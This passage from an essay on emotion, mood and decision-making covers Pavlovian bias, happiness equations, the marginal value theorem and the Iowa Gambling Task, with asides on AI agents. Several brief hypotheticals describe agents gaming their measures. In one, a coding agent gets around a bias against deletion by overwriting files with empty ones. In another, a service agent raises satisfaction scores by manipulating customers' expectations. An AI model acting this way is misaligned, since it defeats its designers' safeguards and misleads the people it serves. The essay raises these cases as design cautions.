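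Other findings fit less well. According to *Readiness for Perception and Action* (2025), the bursts coincide with decisions in the current task and help the person perform it, which is nearly the opposite of interrupting it. *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* (2019) notes that familiar signs of food or a predator can also trigger a burst, so a burst does not require surprise. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (2016) discusses a scanning study in which unexpected change was associated with lower activity near the locus coeruleus. Background activity may have fallen while the bursts grew larger, but the locus coeruleus is hard to identify in a scanner. The evidence that surprise triggers the burst is therefore better than the evidence that the burst stops whatever the brain was doing.

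The listeners in the pupil experiment reacted to sounds that did not matter. An AI agent that did the same, stopping whenever a web page showed something unexpected, would finish few tasks. Programmers specify which interrupts may take control of a computer, and an agent would similarly need to check whether a surprising event matters before stopping for it.

### Chicks that chased their food away

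An interrupt does not determine what the animal does next. Some responses are inborn, and an experimenter can reveal them by creating conditions in which they fail. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) taught 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup. He then put each chick in a narrow runway where a motor moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. Walking 10 centimetres towards the food therefore left a chick 10 centimetres further from it, while walking 10 centimetres away brought it 10 centimetres closer. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they only had to walk further than usual.

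Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it:

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| All the surroundings | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the motor off, every group succeeded at least 96 percent of the time, so the chicks that had failed were able and willing to reach food.

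When only the cup moved, a piece of glittering tape on the wall marked where chick and cup would meet. The chicks in the reversed runway learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. With practice they got worse, as they started turning too early and chasing the cup again. When all the surroundings moved, one chick did well by sidestepping along the runway with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup. It lowered its head when the tape was straight in front of it. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others.

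Hershberger explained the failures through feedback. In his view, a chick chooses something to approach and its legs automatically move to make that thing look larger. In a reversed world, this process increases the error it would normally correct. Later researchers have treated the chicks' behavior as an example of Pavlovian bias. The results fit both explanations, and a young chick may simply find it hard to learn that walking away brings food closer.

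Pigeons provide a cleaner test because they don't have to do anything to get food. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, even though the food comes whether they peck or not. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out that these pigeons start sooner than pigeons that get food only for pecking. In a 1969 version, pecking the key cancelled the food, and the birds still kept pecking. The response also doesn't depend on having fed that way before. Experimenters force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never pecked at food. They still made feeding movements at a lit key paired with food and drinking movements at one paired with water.

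The birds learn that the light predicts food, but they don't have to learn how to respond to it. It is as if evolution had built a tendency to approach whatever predicts food directly into the choice of action, without changing the reward. A pigeon that found pecking rewarding in itself might behave the same way, but a hungry bird would then have to value the peck more than the food it loses. Dayan and colleagues modelled this conflict in a reinforcement learning agent whose reward predictions directly biased its actions. The bias could severely impair the agent's performance, both when pecking cancelled the food and when the agent had to find its way through a maze.

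### When doing nothing wins money

People show a milder form of the same bias. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, gave 47 adults a task with four abstract pictures. After each picture a circle appeared, and the person could press a button or do nothing. Pressing was the right choice for two pictures, and doing nothing was right for the other two. In each pair, one picture offered a chance to win £1 and the other a chance to avoid losing £1. The right choice brought the better outcome 80 percent of the time, and the wrong choice 20 percent. Participants saw each picture 60 times and had to learn the right choices by trial and error.

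They learned equally well from wins and losses overall. But they were better at pressing to win than pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than holding back to win. By the researchers' criteria, 21 of the 47 never properly learned all four rules. A later drug study with the same task, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, gives success rates for people who took a placebo:

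| | Pressing is right | Doing nothing is right |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | 96% | 54% |
| To avoid losing money | 78% | 86% |

Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six mathematical models of how people chose. In the best one, the probability of each action depends on its weight:

weight of pressing = Q(press) + b + πV(s)

weight of doing nothing = Q(nothing)

Q is the learned value of an action, and b is a constant readiness to press. V(s) is the learned value of the picture, whatever the person does, and π (pi) sets the strength of the Pavlovian bias. V(s) is positive when a picture predicts wins, which makes the person more likely to press, and negative when it predicts losses, which makes them less likely to.

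For the picture where doing nothing usually wins, Q(press) is 0.2 and Q(nothing) is 0.8 once the person has learned the odds. If they have been choosing at random, V(s) is 0.5. With b at 0 and π at 1, pressing then has a weight of 0.7, slightly below the 0.8 for doing nothing. As they get better at doing nothing, they win more often and V(s) rises towards 0.8, which raises the weight of pressing towards 1.0. Their success therefore strengthens the urge to press, even though pressing usually loses.

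The bias is in the weights rather than the reward, so a person can know exactly what each action is worth and still choose badly. If the designers of such an agent put the bias into the reward, it would distort Q itself. A model in which people simply felt wins and losses with different force fitted worse. However, the brain scans did not locate a separate source for the Pavlovian signal.

The effect depends on the task. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* found that reward and punishment affected performance in very similar ways when people had to stop one movement and make another. In that task, people saw no picture beforehand showing which action went with which outcome. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* (2024) found that the bias was weaker when happy and angry faces replaced the abstract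 pictures. So even if the link between reward and action is inborn, its influence on choices can vary.

### Plans that people stop considering

A bias can also affect which plans a person thinks through. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 people to plan routes between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a known sum. Routes were two to eight moves long, and eight moves allow 256 possible routes, too many to check one by one.

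The largest win was 140 pence, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the group. In the 140-pence group, people could ignore every route with a large loss at no cost, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the large loss to reach a larger win, so ignoring such routes cost money.

Huys and colleagues modelled planning as a search that can stop after any move, in which case the person treats the rest of the route as worth nothing. They estimated one probability of stopping after a large loss and another after any other move. For example, a route that loses 70 pence and then wins 140 has a true total of 70. If the person has a 20 percent chance of stopping after the loss, the route looks worth −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 pence. If the chance is 60 percent, it looks worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 pence,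 and the person will prefer a route that earns nothing.

Forty of the 46 participants were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency, which the researchers call pruning, was no weaker in the groups where it cost money. Participants weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal wins, but this did not account for the pruning. On a three-move route, people in the 70-pence group accepted a large early loss to reach the win behind it, but they tended to avoid the same three moves at the end of a five-move route.

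The experiment also produced behaviour closer to the pigeons'. One move lost 20 pence but let people reach the 140-pence win on a later move. With at least two moves left, people rightly chose it about 90 percent of the time. With one move left, they could no longer reach the win, and the alternative would have earned them 20 pence, but they still chose the losing move about 40 percent of the time.

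An AI agent that plans long tasks has to prune some plans to save effort, but it is dangerous to prune them by the size of the first setback. A coding agent that abandoned every plan whose first step made tests fail would never reorganize a large program, because doing so usually breaks things for a while.

### Safe before learning, at a price

In "Algorithms for survival" (2017), Dominik Bach and Peter Dayan offer an explanation that could cover all these findings. Decision theory defines the best action in a dangerous situation, but no brain could do the calculation in time. They conjecture that brains instead use pre-programmed algorithms that give approximate answers, and that these algorithms produce the behaviour people recognize as emotional. Their main example is a nearby threat. Freezing at the sight of a predator, approaching a sign of food and dropping a plan after a loss would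 all be approximations of this kind, good on average in the conditions that shaped them.

Dayan and Seymour point out in *Values and actions in aversion* that fixed responses spare an animal the danger of learning by trial and error. An animal that can learn any action will make mistakes while learning, and a mouse's first mistake with a hawk could kill it.

In the models above, if we leave out random lapses, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its weight. An untrained agent that gives equal weight to a safe action and a fatal one will choose the fatal one half the time. If its designer adds a bias of 3 to the weight of the safe action, the chance of a fatal choice falls to about 5 percent before the agent has learned anything.

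Now suppose the once fatal action becomes harmless and worth 1 more than the safe one. An agent without the bias would learn this and choose the better action 73 percent of the time. An agent with the bias would choose it only 12 percent of the time, even after learning both values perfectly. It would also learn them slowly, because it would rarely try the better action. A designer could let the bias fade with experience, but the agent would then need a safe way to get that experience, such as a simulation or a person's advice.

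A bias on action gives the agent no extra reward to hack, but the agent can still learn to get around it. The sidestepping chick reached its food by keeping its eyes off the cup, and a coding agent with a bias against the delete command might learn to overwrite files with empty ones. The bias therefore has to depend on an action's effects, not just its name. Researchers have also tried giving artificial agents fear signals, which an engineer can revise in an afternoon.

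### Small stakes

Participants could earn small sums for their performance, at most £20 in the planning task and £35 in the go/no-go task. Small stakes are enough to show that a bias exists, because a person who was only calculating would have no reason to press for wins and hold back from losses when the rules reward the opposite. Repeated choices also let researchers estimate where the bias enters the decision process, which a single real emergency could not.

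These experiments are much less useful for measuring how strong the bias would be in real danger. Fear might make it stronger, or people might think harder when more depended on the answer. *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2023) used electric shocks instead of lost money in the go/no-go task to make punishment as effective as possible, but any shock an ethics committee will approve is much less threatening than a predator. People in the money tasks also didn't have to feel afraid for the bias to appear, so the results concern the control of action more than the experience of fear.

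The tasks also leave out mistakes that end all further learning, which is where a fixed response should be most useful. A participant who chooses badly loses a pound and still has dozens of trials in which to improve.

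## Experiments on mood and learning

A single cue can trigger the fixed responses in those experiments within seconds. Mood builds up over many events, and good or bad experience in one setting can change how readily an animal responds to possible rewards or threats in another. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, argue that mood probably has an important use because so many kinds of animals seem to have it. To find out what that use is, researchers have written mood as an equation and fitted it to the ratings people give while gambling for small sums.

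### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment, on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. People started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Their ratings rose and fell along the way, and this equation described the changes best:

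happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each Σ sums over trials j, from the first to the current one, t. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline happiness. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, if the person chose to gamble. RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ give the change in happiness per pound. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a win just now.

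Suppose that w₂ is 3 and w₃ is 5. Someone who gambles on £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1. If they get nothing, the prediction error is −£1 and their happiness changes by 3 × 1 − 5 × 1 = −2. Someone who gambles between nothing and losing £2 has an expected value of −£1. If they also get nothing, their happiness changes by −3 + 5 = +2. Because w₃ was larger than w₂ in every experiment, a higher expectation made people happier while they waited but less happy once they knew the result.

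A brain could do this by storing one number, a running total, instead of remembering 150 trials. After each trial, it would multiply the total by γ and add the latest contribution.

To test whether people were only reporting how much they thought they had won, Rutledge and colleagues showed 22 people their earnings throughout the task. Recent expectations and prediction errors still explained the ratings. In another version, 21 people never learned the results of about half their gambles, but choosing a gamble with a positive expected value still made them happier. In a shorter smartphone game, 18,420 unpaid players made more than 200,000 ratings while playing for points, and all three weights were again positive. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021 mostly confirmed the results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*,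 an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

In the scanner, the equation explained about 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, also correlated with later happiness, but the analysis did not show that events affected feelings through this activity.

### Why a running summary could help

The equation describes what changes mood but doesn't explain what mood is for. Eldar, Rutledge, Dolan and Niv suggested a purpose for it in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*. In their example, an animal forages in a forest where rain has improved every tree. If it learned about each tree separately, it would be slow to notice the overall improvement. They proposed that a few pleasant surprises improve the animal's mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is. Suppose the animal expects 4 fruits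 from a tree and finds 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expectation rises to 4.2. If a good mood makes the 6 fruits count as 8, its expectation rises to 4.4. The animal still has to visit each tree, but one visit now changes its estimate about as much as two would have without the good mood.

Mood could also help when one improvement predicts another, as in early spring. An ordinary learner lags behind a steady trend. If the fruit on a tree increases by 0.5 per visit and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate settles 5 fruits below the truth. A good mood would narrow that gap. Eldar and his co-authors show that such a bias follows from statistical inference about the average reward and its momentum, the rate at which it is changing.

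The bias is useful only until expectations catch up, and only if people learn equally well from good and bad surprises. Suppose an outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and someone learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises and 0.1 from bad ones. Their expectation will settle around +0.33, although the true average is 0. From then on, their average prediction error is −0.33, and their mood stays low even though outcomes have not got worse. The paper suggests that something like this may contribute to depression.

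### How mood and expectations can swing

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had already put the two-way influence into a reinforcement learning model:

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

δ = perceived reward − v

v ← v + ηᵥδ

h ← h + ηₕ(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

Here r is the actual reward and v is the expected reward. The prediction error δ updates both v and h, a running average of recent errors. The tanh function converts h into a mood, m, between −1 and 1. The two η terms set how quickly expectation and mood change. The parameter f sets how strongly mood affects perception. When f is 1, mood has no effect. When f is 1.5, a reward of 10 seems like 15 in the best mood and 6.7 in the worst.

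Consider an agent that receives a reward of exactly 10 every time but starts out expecting 8, with a neutral mood and both η terms at 0.5. If f is 1, its expectation rises to 9, then 9.5, and settles at 10. If f is 1.5, this happens instead:

| Reward number | Mood beforehand | Perceived reward | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 10.0 | +2.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 13.6 | +4.6 | 11.3 |
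| 4 | 1.00 | 15.0 | +1.8 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 14.6 | +0.1 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 13.4 | −1.1 | 14.0 |
| 8 | −0.12 | 9.5 | −4.4 | 11.8 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 6.7 | −2.6 | 8.0 |
| 13 | −0.88 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 10.2 | +2.8 | 8.8 |

The first small surprise lifts the agent's mood, which inflates the second reward and causes a bigger surprise. By the sixth reward, the agent has come to expect the inflated rewards, so it is no longer surprised and its mood fades. An ordinary reward of 10 then disappoints it, and the same process drives its mood down. After the thirteenth reward, the process reverses again and the cycle repeats.

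Eldar and Niv worked out when the swings never die away. After any initial surprise, they continue if

f > e^((1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ)/r)

With equal η terms, the limit is about 1.22 for a reward of 10 and about 1.02 for a reward of 100. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change which policy is best, but it could make a stable agent of this kind unstable.

### Prizes, quizzes and an antidepressant

Eldar and Niv tested for this feedback by having 56 people play games with slot machines that paid 25 cents at fixed odds. Between the first and second games, a rigged wheel of fortune gave half the players $7 and took $7 from the others. On a scale from −5 to 5, winners' mood ratings rose by 0.38 and losers' fell by 0.97. The difference had largely faded by the third game.

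In a final test, players chose between machines that paid equally often, some from before the draw and some from after it. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood preferred machines they had played after winning the draw or before losing it. Those with low scores showed no such preference. The draw did not bias people's estimates of how often each machine paid, so it had probably raised or lowered the value high scorers placed on each payout, as the model predicts.

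The result was borderline in each of the two groups tested, one inside a scanner and one outside, although the results were consistent. Oddly, people with stable moods lacked a bias that is supposed to be useful, perhaps because they recognized that one slot machine's payouts don't help predict another's. Because each person had only one draw, the experiment did not test whether moods swing back and forth as they do in the model. Eldar and Niv note that testing this would take a series of mood-changing outcomes.

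Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, used a similar wheel to study citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin levels. They gave 64 healthy volunteers either the drug or a placebo for a week. Each volunteer won £7 to £9 in one session and lost a similar amount in another. The drug increased volunteers' preference for pictures they had learned about after a win, but had no matching effect after a loss. It did not change how happy they felt after winning or losing, or how well they learned which pictures paid. If the same happens in patients, the drug could improve mood gradually by giving good moments more influence on what people learn. That might help explain why antidepressants take weeks to work, but a one-week study of healthy volunteers cannot establish this.

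Mood can also affect a decision without any learning. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, alternated general-knowledge questions with offers of an unrelated challenge, in which people could win a few euros by squeezing a handgrip with the right force or lose a few if they failed. The researchers secretly varied the difficulty of the questions and told people that some wrong answers were right. A run of good feedback improved people's mood but not their confidence about the handgrip. When brain activity indicated a better mood, people gave more weight to possible gains and less to possible losses. Between the lowest and highest moods, the probability of accepting the challenge changed by about 4 percentage points overall but by about 15 points when the decision was close.

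Other ways of changing emotion have had less effect on learning. In *What is in the feedback?*, people who had been made sad learned the odds as well as people in a happy or neutral mood. Brown (2026), in *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, showed 56 students pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures just before each result. The pictures changed how closely the brain's electrical activity followed prediction errors but barely affected the students' choices. A picture shown for two seconds may not create a mood, and the effect of sadness could depend on its cause. Still, the evidence that mood distorts learning comes mainly from experiments with unexpected wins and losses of money.

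### Happiness follows what people need to learn

In most gambling tasks, a large prize is both a good outcome and a surprise. Bastien Blain and Robb Rutledge separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. They asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. People saw the prize for each car before choosing, and its size varied at random, so they only had to learn how often each car won. In one version the better car won 80 percent of the time throughout, and in another the cars swapped odds every 20 races.

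People considered both the prize and the odds when they chose, but their happiness followed the probability prediction error. This is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated chance of winning. If someone thought their car had an 80 percent chance of winning, a win gave an error of +0.2 and a loss gave −0.8, whatever the prize. In both versions, a model with these errors explained happiness better than one with ordinary reward prediction errors.

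*A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* did find that recent rewards predicted happiness in a different learning task. The two results are compatible if a reward in that task also carried information about which option to choose. But the gamblers in Rutledge and colleagues' original study had nothing to learn, and their happiness still followed reward prediction errors. Perhaps people summarize their errors in whatever they are trying to predict, and use errors about money when there is nothing else to predict.

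Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed a rival account in 2022, in which mood is a running average of advantage. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the agent would usually do in that situation. For example, an investor picks at random between two funds and expects 3 percent from either. Hers returns 5 percent, a prediction error of +2. Then she learns that the other fund returned 10 percent. Choosing at random would have earned 7.5 percent on average, so the advantage of her choice was −2.5. If mood follows advantage, she should feel worse after learning about the other fund, as many people would.

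Bennett and his co-authors also proposed a different role for this kind of mood. A learner that adjusts its policy directly can use the running average to keep moving in a direction that has recently worked, much as engineers add momentum when training neural networks. Mood would then speed up learning about what to do, whereas in the forest example it speeds up learning about what to expect.

An experiment can distinguish between the accounts only if participants learn what rewards they missed. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, a study of 22 people, Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024) adopted the advantage-based definition of mood but calculated mood from Eldar and Niv's prediction errors. They did not ask participants how they felt. Their finding that mood affected perceived reward therefore does not favour either account.

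### How reliable the measurements are

Researchers hope to use these equations to describe individuals, which works only if a person gets similar results when retested. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 healthy volunteers twice, two weeks apart, on a lottery, a quiz or a set of puzzles. The weight of feedback on mood was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.62 between sessions. Baseline mood was about as stable in the quiz and the puzzles, but not in the lottery. The forgetting factor was much less stable.

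The effect of mood on perceived feedback was the hardest part to measure. Carrillo and colleagues generated artificial ratings from known settings and tried to recover those settings. With realistic noise, their estimates of this effect correlated below 0.4 with the true values. One reason is that a longer memory for events has a similar effect on ratings. Among the volunteers, the average effect of mood on perceived feedback did not differ from zero, even though the model that included it fitted best overall.

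The simulations also weaken a result from Vinckier and colleagues' 2018 study, which asked for mood ratings on only some trials and estimated the rest by linear interpolation. Carrillo and colleagues, who include Vinckier, found that this method favours complicated models, including the one the 2018 study selected, even when a simple model produced the data.

The claim that recent events move mood is therefore better supported than the claim that mood changes how good events seem. The wheel-of-fortune studies are less affected by this problem because they measured the effect of mood from people's choices. Even the first claim does not hold for everyone. The best model outperformed a model of steady drift over time for about 70 percent of people in the quiz and the puzzles, but for only 54 percent in the lottery.

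### When to give up

An animal whose tree is running out of fruit has to decide when to leave. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, it should leave when its current rate of return falls below the average rate for the whole environment, counting the time spent travelling.

Suppose each bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next bush is four minutes away. An animal that leaves each bush after four minutes collects 28 berries every eight minutes, or 3.5 a minute. Leaving after three minutes would lower the average to 3.4, and staying for a fifth would lower it to 3.3. The animal should leave sooner when the alternatives are better. If the next bush were only half a minute away, it should leave after two minutes, and it would collect 7.2 berries a minute.

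The average rate also determines how hard to work. Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2007 that an animal that takes its time gives up whatever it could have earned meanwhile. If an action takes time τ (tau), hurrying costs C/τ in effort and delay costs R̄τ in lost reward, where R̄ is the average reward rate. The total is smallest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

If the average reward rate quadruples, the animal should act twice as fast. Niv and her colleagues suggested that the background level of dopamine represents this average, while brief bursts signal prediction errors. Carver and Scheier predicted that people ease off when they make unexpectedly fast progress towards one goal. This need not conflict with the animal acting faster, which depends on the average rate of reward from all sources.

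Average reward and momentum differ when rewards are high but steady. Nothing is surprising, so a mood based on prediction errors returns to neutral while the average stays high. In Carrillo and colleagues' own model, mood follows the average net value of actions. Such a mood would help an animal decide whether effort is worthwhile, but would be less useful for detecting change.

### Mood in agents on long tasks

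When an AI agent updates 200 files for a new version of a software library, one cause can affect many of the results, as in the forest after rain. If the first five files take twice as long as predicted, the agent should revise its estimate for the other 195 before it opens them. It could detect the shared cause with little compute by keeping a running average of its errors. The average should cover only related work, because trouble with this library is little help in predicting how long the documentation will take.

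The designer would do better to use that average to adjust forecasts or learning rates than to let it change the reward. In Eldar and Niv's model, the agent ends up with wrong values for a reward that never varied. *The pursuit of happiness* reports that making simulated agents' rewards depend on expectations and comparisons sped up learning in many environments but could make the agents' evaluations unstable.

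The marginal value theorem needs adapting to tasks that give reward only at the end, since their current reward rate is zero until the last step. An agent could instead use its estimated chance of success, ignoring the time it has already spent. Suppose a repair is worth 10 points, the agent has a 20 percent chance of finishing it in the next hour and little chance after that, and other work earns 3 points an hour. Another hour on the repair is worth 2 points on average, so the agent should stop and report that it is stuck. If it finds a clue that raises the chance to 50 percent, the hour is worth 5 points and it should continue.

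This rule can go wrong if the points are a poor measure of what the designer wants. An agent that compares every task with its average will drop difficult work for easy work that scores well.

An agent rewarded for beating expectations could lower its own expectations, as could one rewarded for Carver and Scheier's measure of progress. It could also lower other people's. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that passengers should be happier about a one-hour flight delay if the airline first warns them of a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay. A customer-service agent trained on momentary satisfaction could learn to give such warnings without reducing delays. Asking customers again a week later might help, because the effect of the warning should have faded by then.

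The experiments on mood used small prizes, and their sessions were too short to show whether a running summary helps anyone through days of work. They also mostly used gambles and questions with unrelated outcomes, so carrying a mood from one to the next had no benefit. A direct test for software would compare agents with and without such a summary on two sets of long tasks, where only the first set has difficulties with a common cause. The summary should help on the first set and do little harm on the second, judged by the finished work rather than the agents' own scores.

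## Brain damage and the ability to decide

Experimenters can lift or lower a volunteer's mood, but they can't remove emotion to see what the person would do without it. Brain damage sometimes comes close to removing it. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described one such case in a November 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man still spoke well, solved small puzzles and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

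Sutskever took the case as a hint that emotions may modulate the human value function, a person's estimate of how well things will turn out, in a way that evolution has hard-coded. He suggested that people may need this to be effective in the world. He also thought it possible that a language model could learn something equivalent from its training text.

### Why a value function would help

Sutskever expected value functions to make training on long tasks more efficient, because a model could learn before its solution is graded. For example, if the model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a proof and then estimates that the approach won't work, that estimate could immediately count against the decision to try it.

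Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn, a point he attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. There are a great many possible half-finished attempts, and a programmer can start from a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever expected deep learning to learn them anyway, and researchers have since found evidence that language models already track their own progress. But Sutskever said that developers can do everything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. He thought a more basic problem was that models generalize much worse than people.

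Sutskever also argued that emotions are useful in many settings because they are simple. Complex mechanisms can be very useful, but they work in fewer situations. Most human emotions come from mammals that lived in a very different world, and they still serve people well. He named hunger and addiction as possible exceptions, since hunger guides people badly where food is abundant. These exceptions suggest that a simple signal carries over to a new setting only if its trigger still goes together with what the animal needs.

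### EVR and Elliot

Sutskever didn't name the patient he described, but the case resembles that of EVR, a man the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio wrote about in 1985. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour along with tissue from the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes. EVR's measured intelligence remained superior, yet he could no longer meet his responsibilities at work or at home. Because the tests found so little wrong, some people thought he was faking. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared menus, seating plans and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. Eight years later he was no better. Patients with damage higher up or further out in the frontal lobes didn't have the same problems.

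Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) made a similar patient famous under the name Elliot. His knowledge, attention, memory and language were intact, but he felt very little. When he was shown pictures of disasters, he said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. In the laboratory he could list many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do. Elliot and EVR are so alike, including the tumour and the tests, that they are probably the same man, so they should not count as two independent cases.

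A more accurate value function might not have helped EVR choose a restaurant. If two places are about equally good, accurate estimates will be about equal too, and the diner needs a reason to stop comparing. Suppose the best and worst choices differ by 1 point and an hour of the evening is worth 3 points. Comparing for more than 20 minutes then loses more than it could gain. Simon's rule of stopping at a good enough result would have let EVR settle on a restaurant. An AI agent that deliberates at length over the name of a variable has a similar fault, which its designer can correct by taking the value of time into account.

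### Somatic markers and the card game

Damasio proposed that people learn to associate kinds of outcome with states of the body, such as a lurch in the stomach. When they later consider an option that might lead to such an outcome, part of that state returns before they have reasoned about it. He called these states somatic markers. A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive. Either can act without the person noticing, and sometimes the brain may only simulate the bodily state. In Damasio's account, feelings direct a person to the part of the problem where logic can be useful, but they don't make the decision. Someone who lacks them therefore has far more to reason about.

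In reinforcement learning terms, a marker is a learned estimate of an option's value. Under the hypothesis, this estimate affects the decision through an emotional reaction in the body, or through the brain's imitation of one. Without that second claim, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the idea that people need value estimates to choose.

To measure the problem, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa devised a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Nobody tells them when the game will end or how the decks differ.

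| Decks | Win on every card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that EVR's surgeons had cut into. They paused the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what players knew. In the seconds before each choice, they also recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly.

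Healthy players began to sweat when they were about to draw from the bad decks, and began to prefer the good ones, before they could say why. On average they voiced a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. The patients did not sweat beforehand and kept drawing from the bad decks. Three of them continued to choose those decks even after working out that they were bad, and three healthy players chose well without ever working it out.

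The patients' skin responded after they had won or lost, but not beforehand. They therefore still had some emotional reactions, whereas Sutskever's description would suggest they had lost them all.

### What the players knew

People often know more than they volunteer when an experimenter asks an open question. Maia and McClelland (*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, 2004) therefore had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. The group with the original questions largely reproduced the Iowa findings. In the questionnaire group, most students could already identify a good deck at card 20, based on the cards they had seen, and they knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. So sweating could be a result of what players knew rather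 than a guide to their choices, though the experiment did not show that conscious knowledge guided those choices either.

Skin conductance also measures arousal rather than valence. When another group altered the decks so that the good ones had the bigger swings, players sweated more before choosing the good decks. Damasio's group replied that the body may mark good options as well as bad ones. But if both kinds of marker make people sweat, they can't use sweating to decide whether to take a card, and the group had not identified another bodily signal they could use.

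Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis had never depended on players not knowing which decks were better. They said it concerns whether an emotional signal is present, conscious or not. Their main evidence came from patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. They added that such patients can understand a situation well and still decide badly, and they thought it significant that healthy students also chose less well than their knowledge allowed. Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the students' choices more simply, arguing that anyone still unsure about the decks should sometimes try the others to learn more.

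Later work has given the hypothesis weak support. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating in advance and success in the game, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in players' success. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and journals had probably favoured positive results. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the detailed questionnaire with skin measurements. They found no difference in advance sweating between good and bad decks until players knew enough to choose well, and they note that the difference reported in 1997 was not statistically significant. Russo (2017), in *Go for broke*, reports that players who had to try to lose money, which swaps the good and bad decks,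 learned to do so, again without consistent help from their skin responses.

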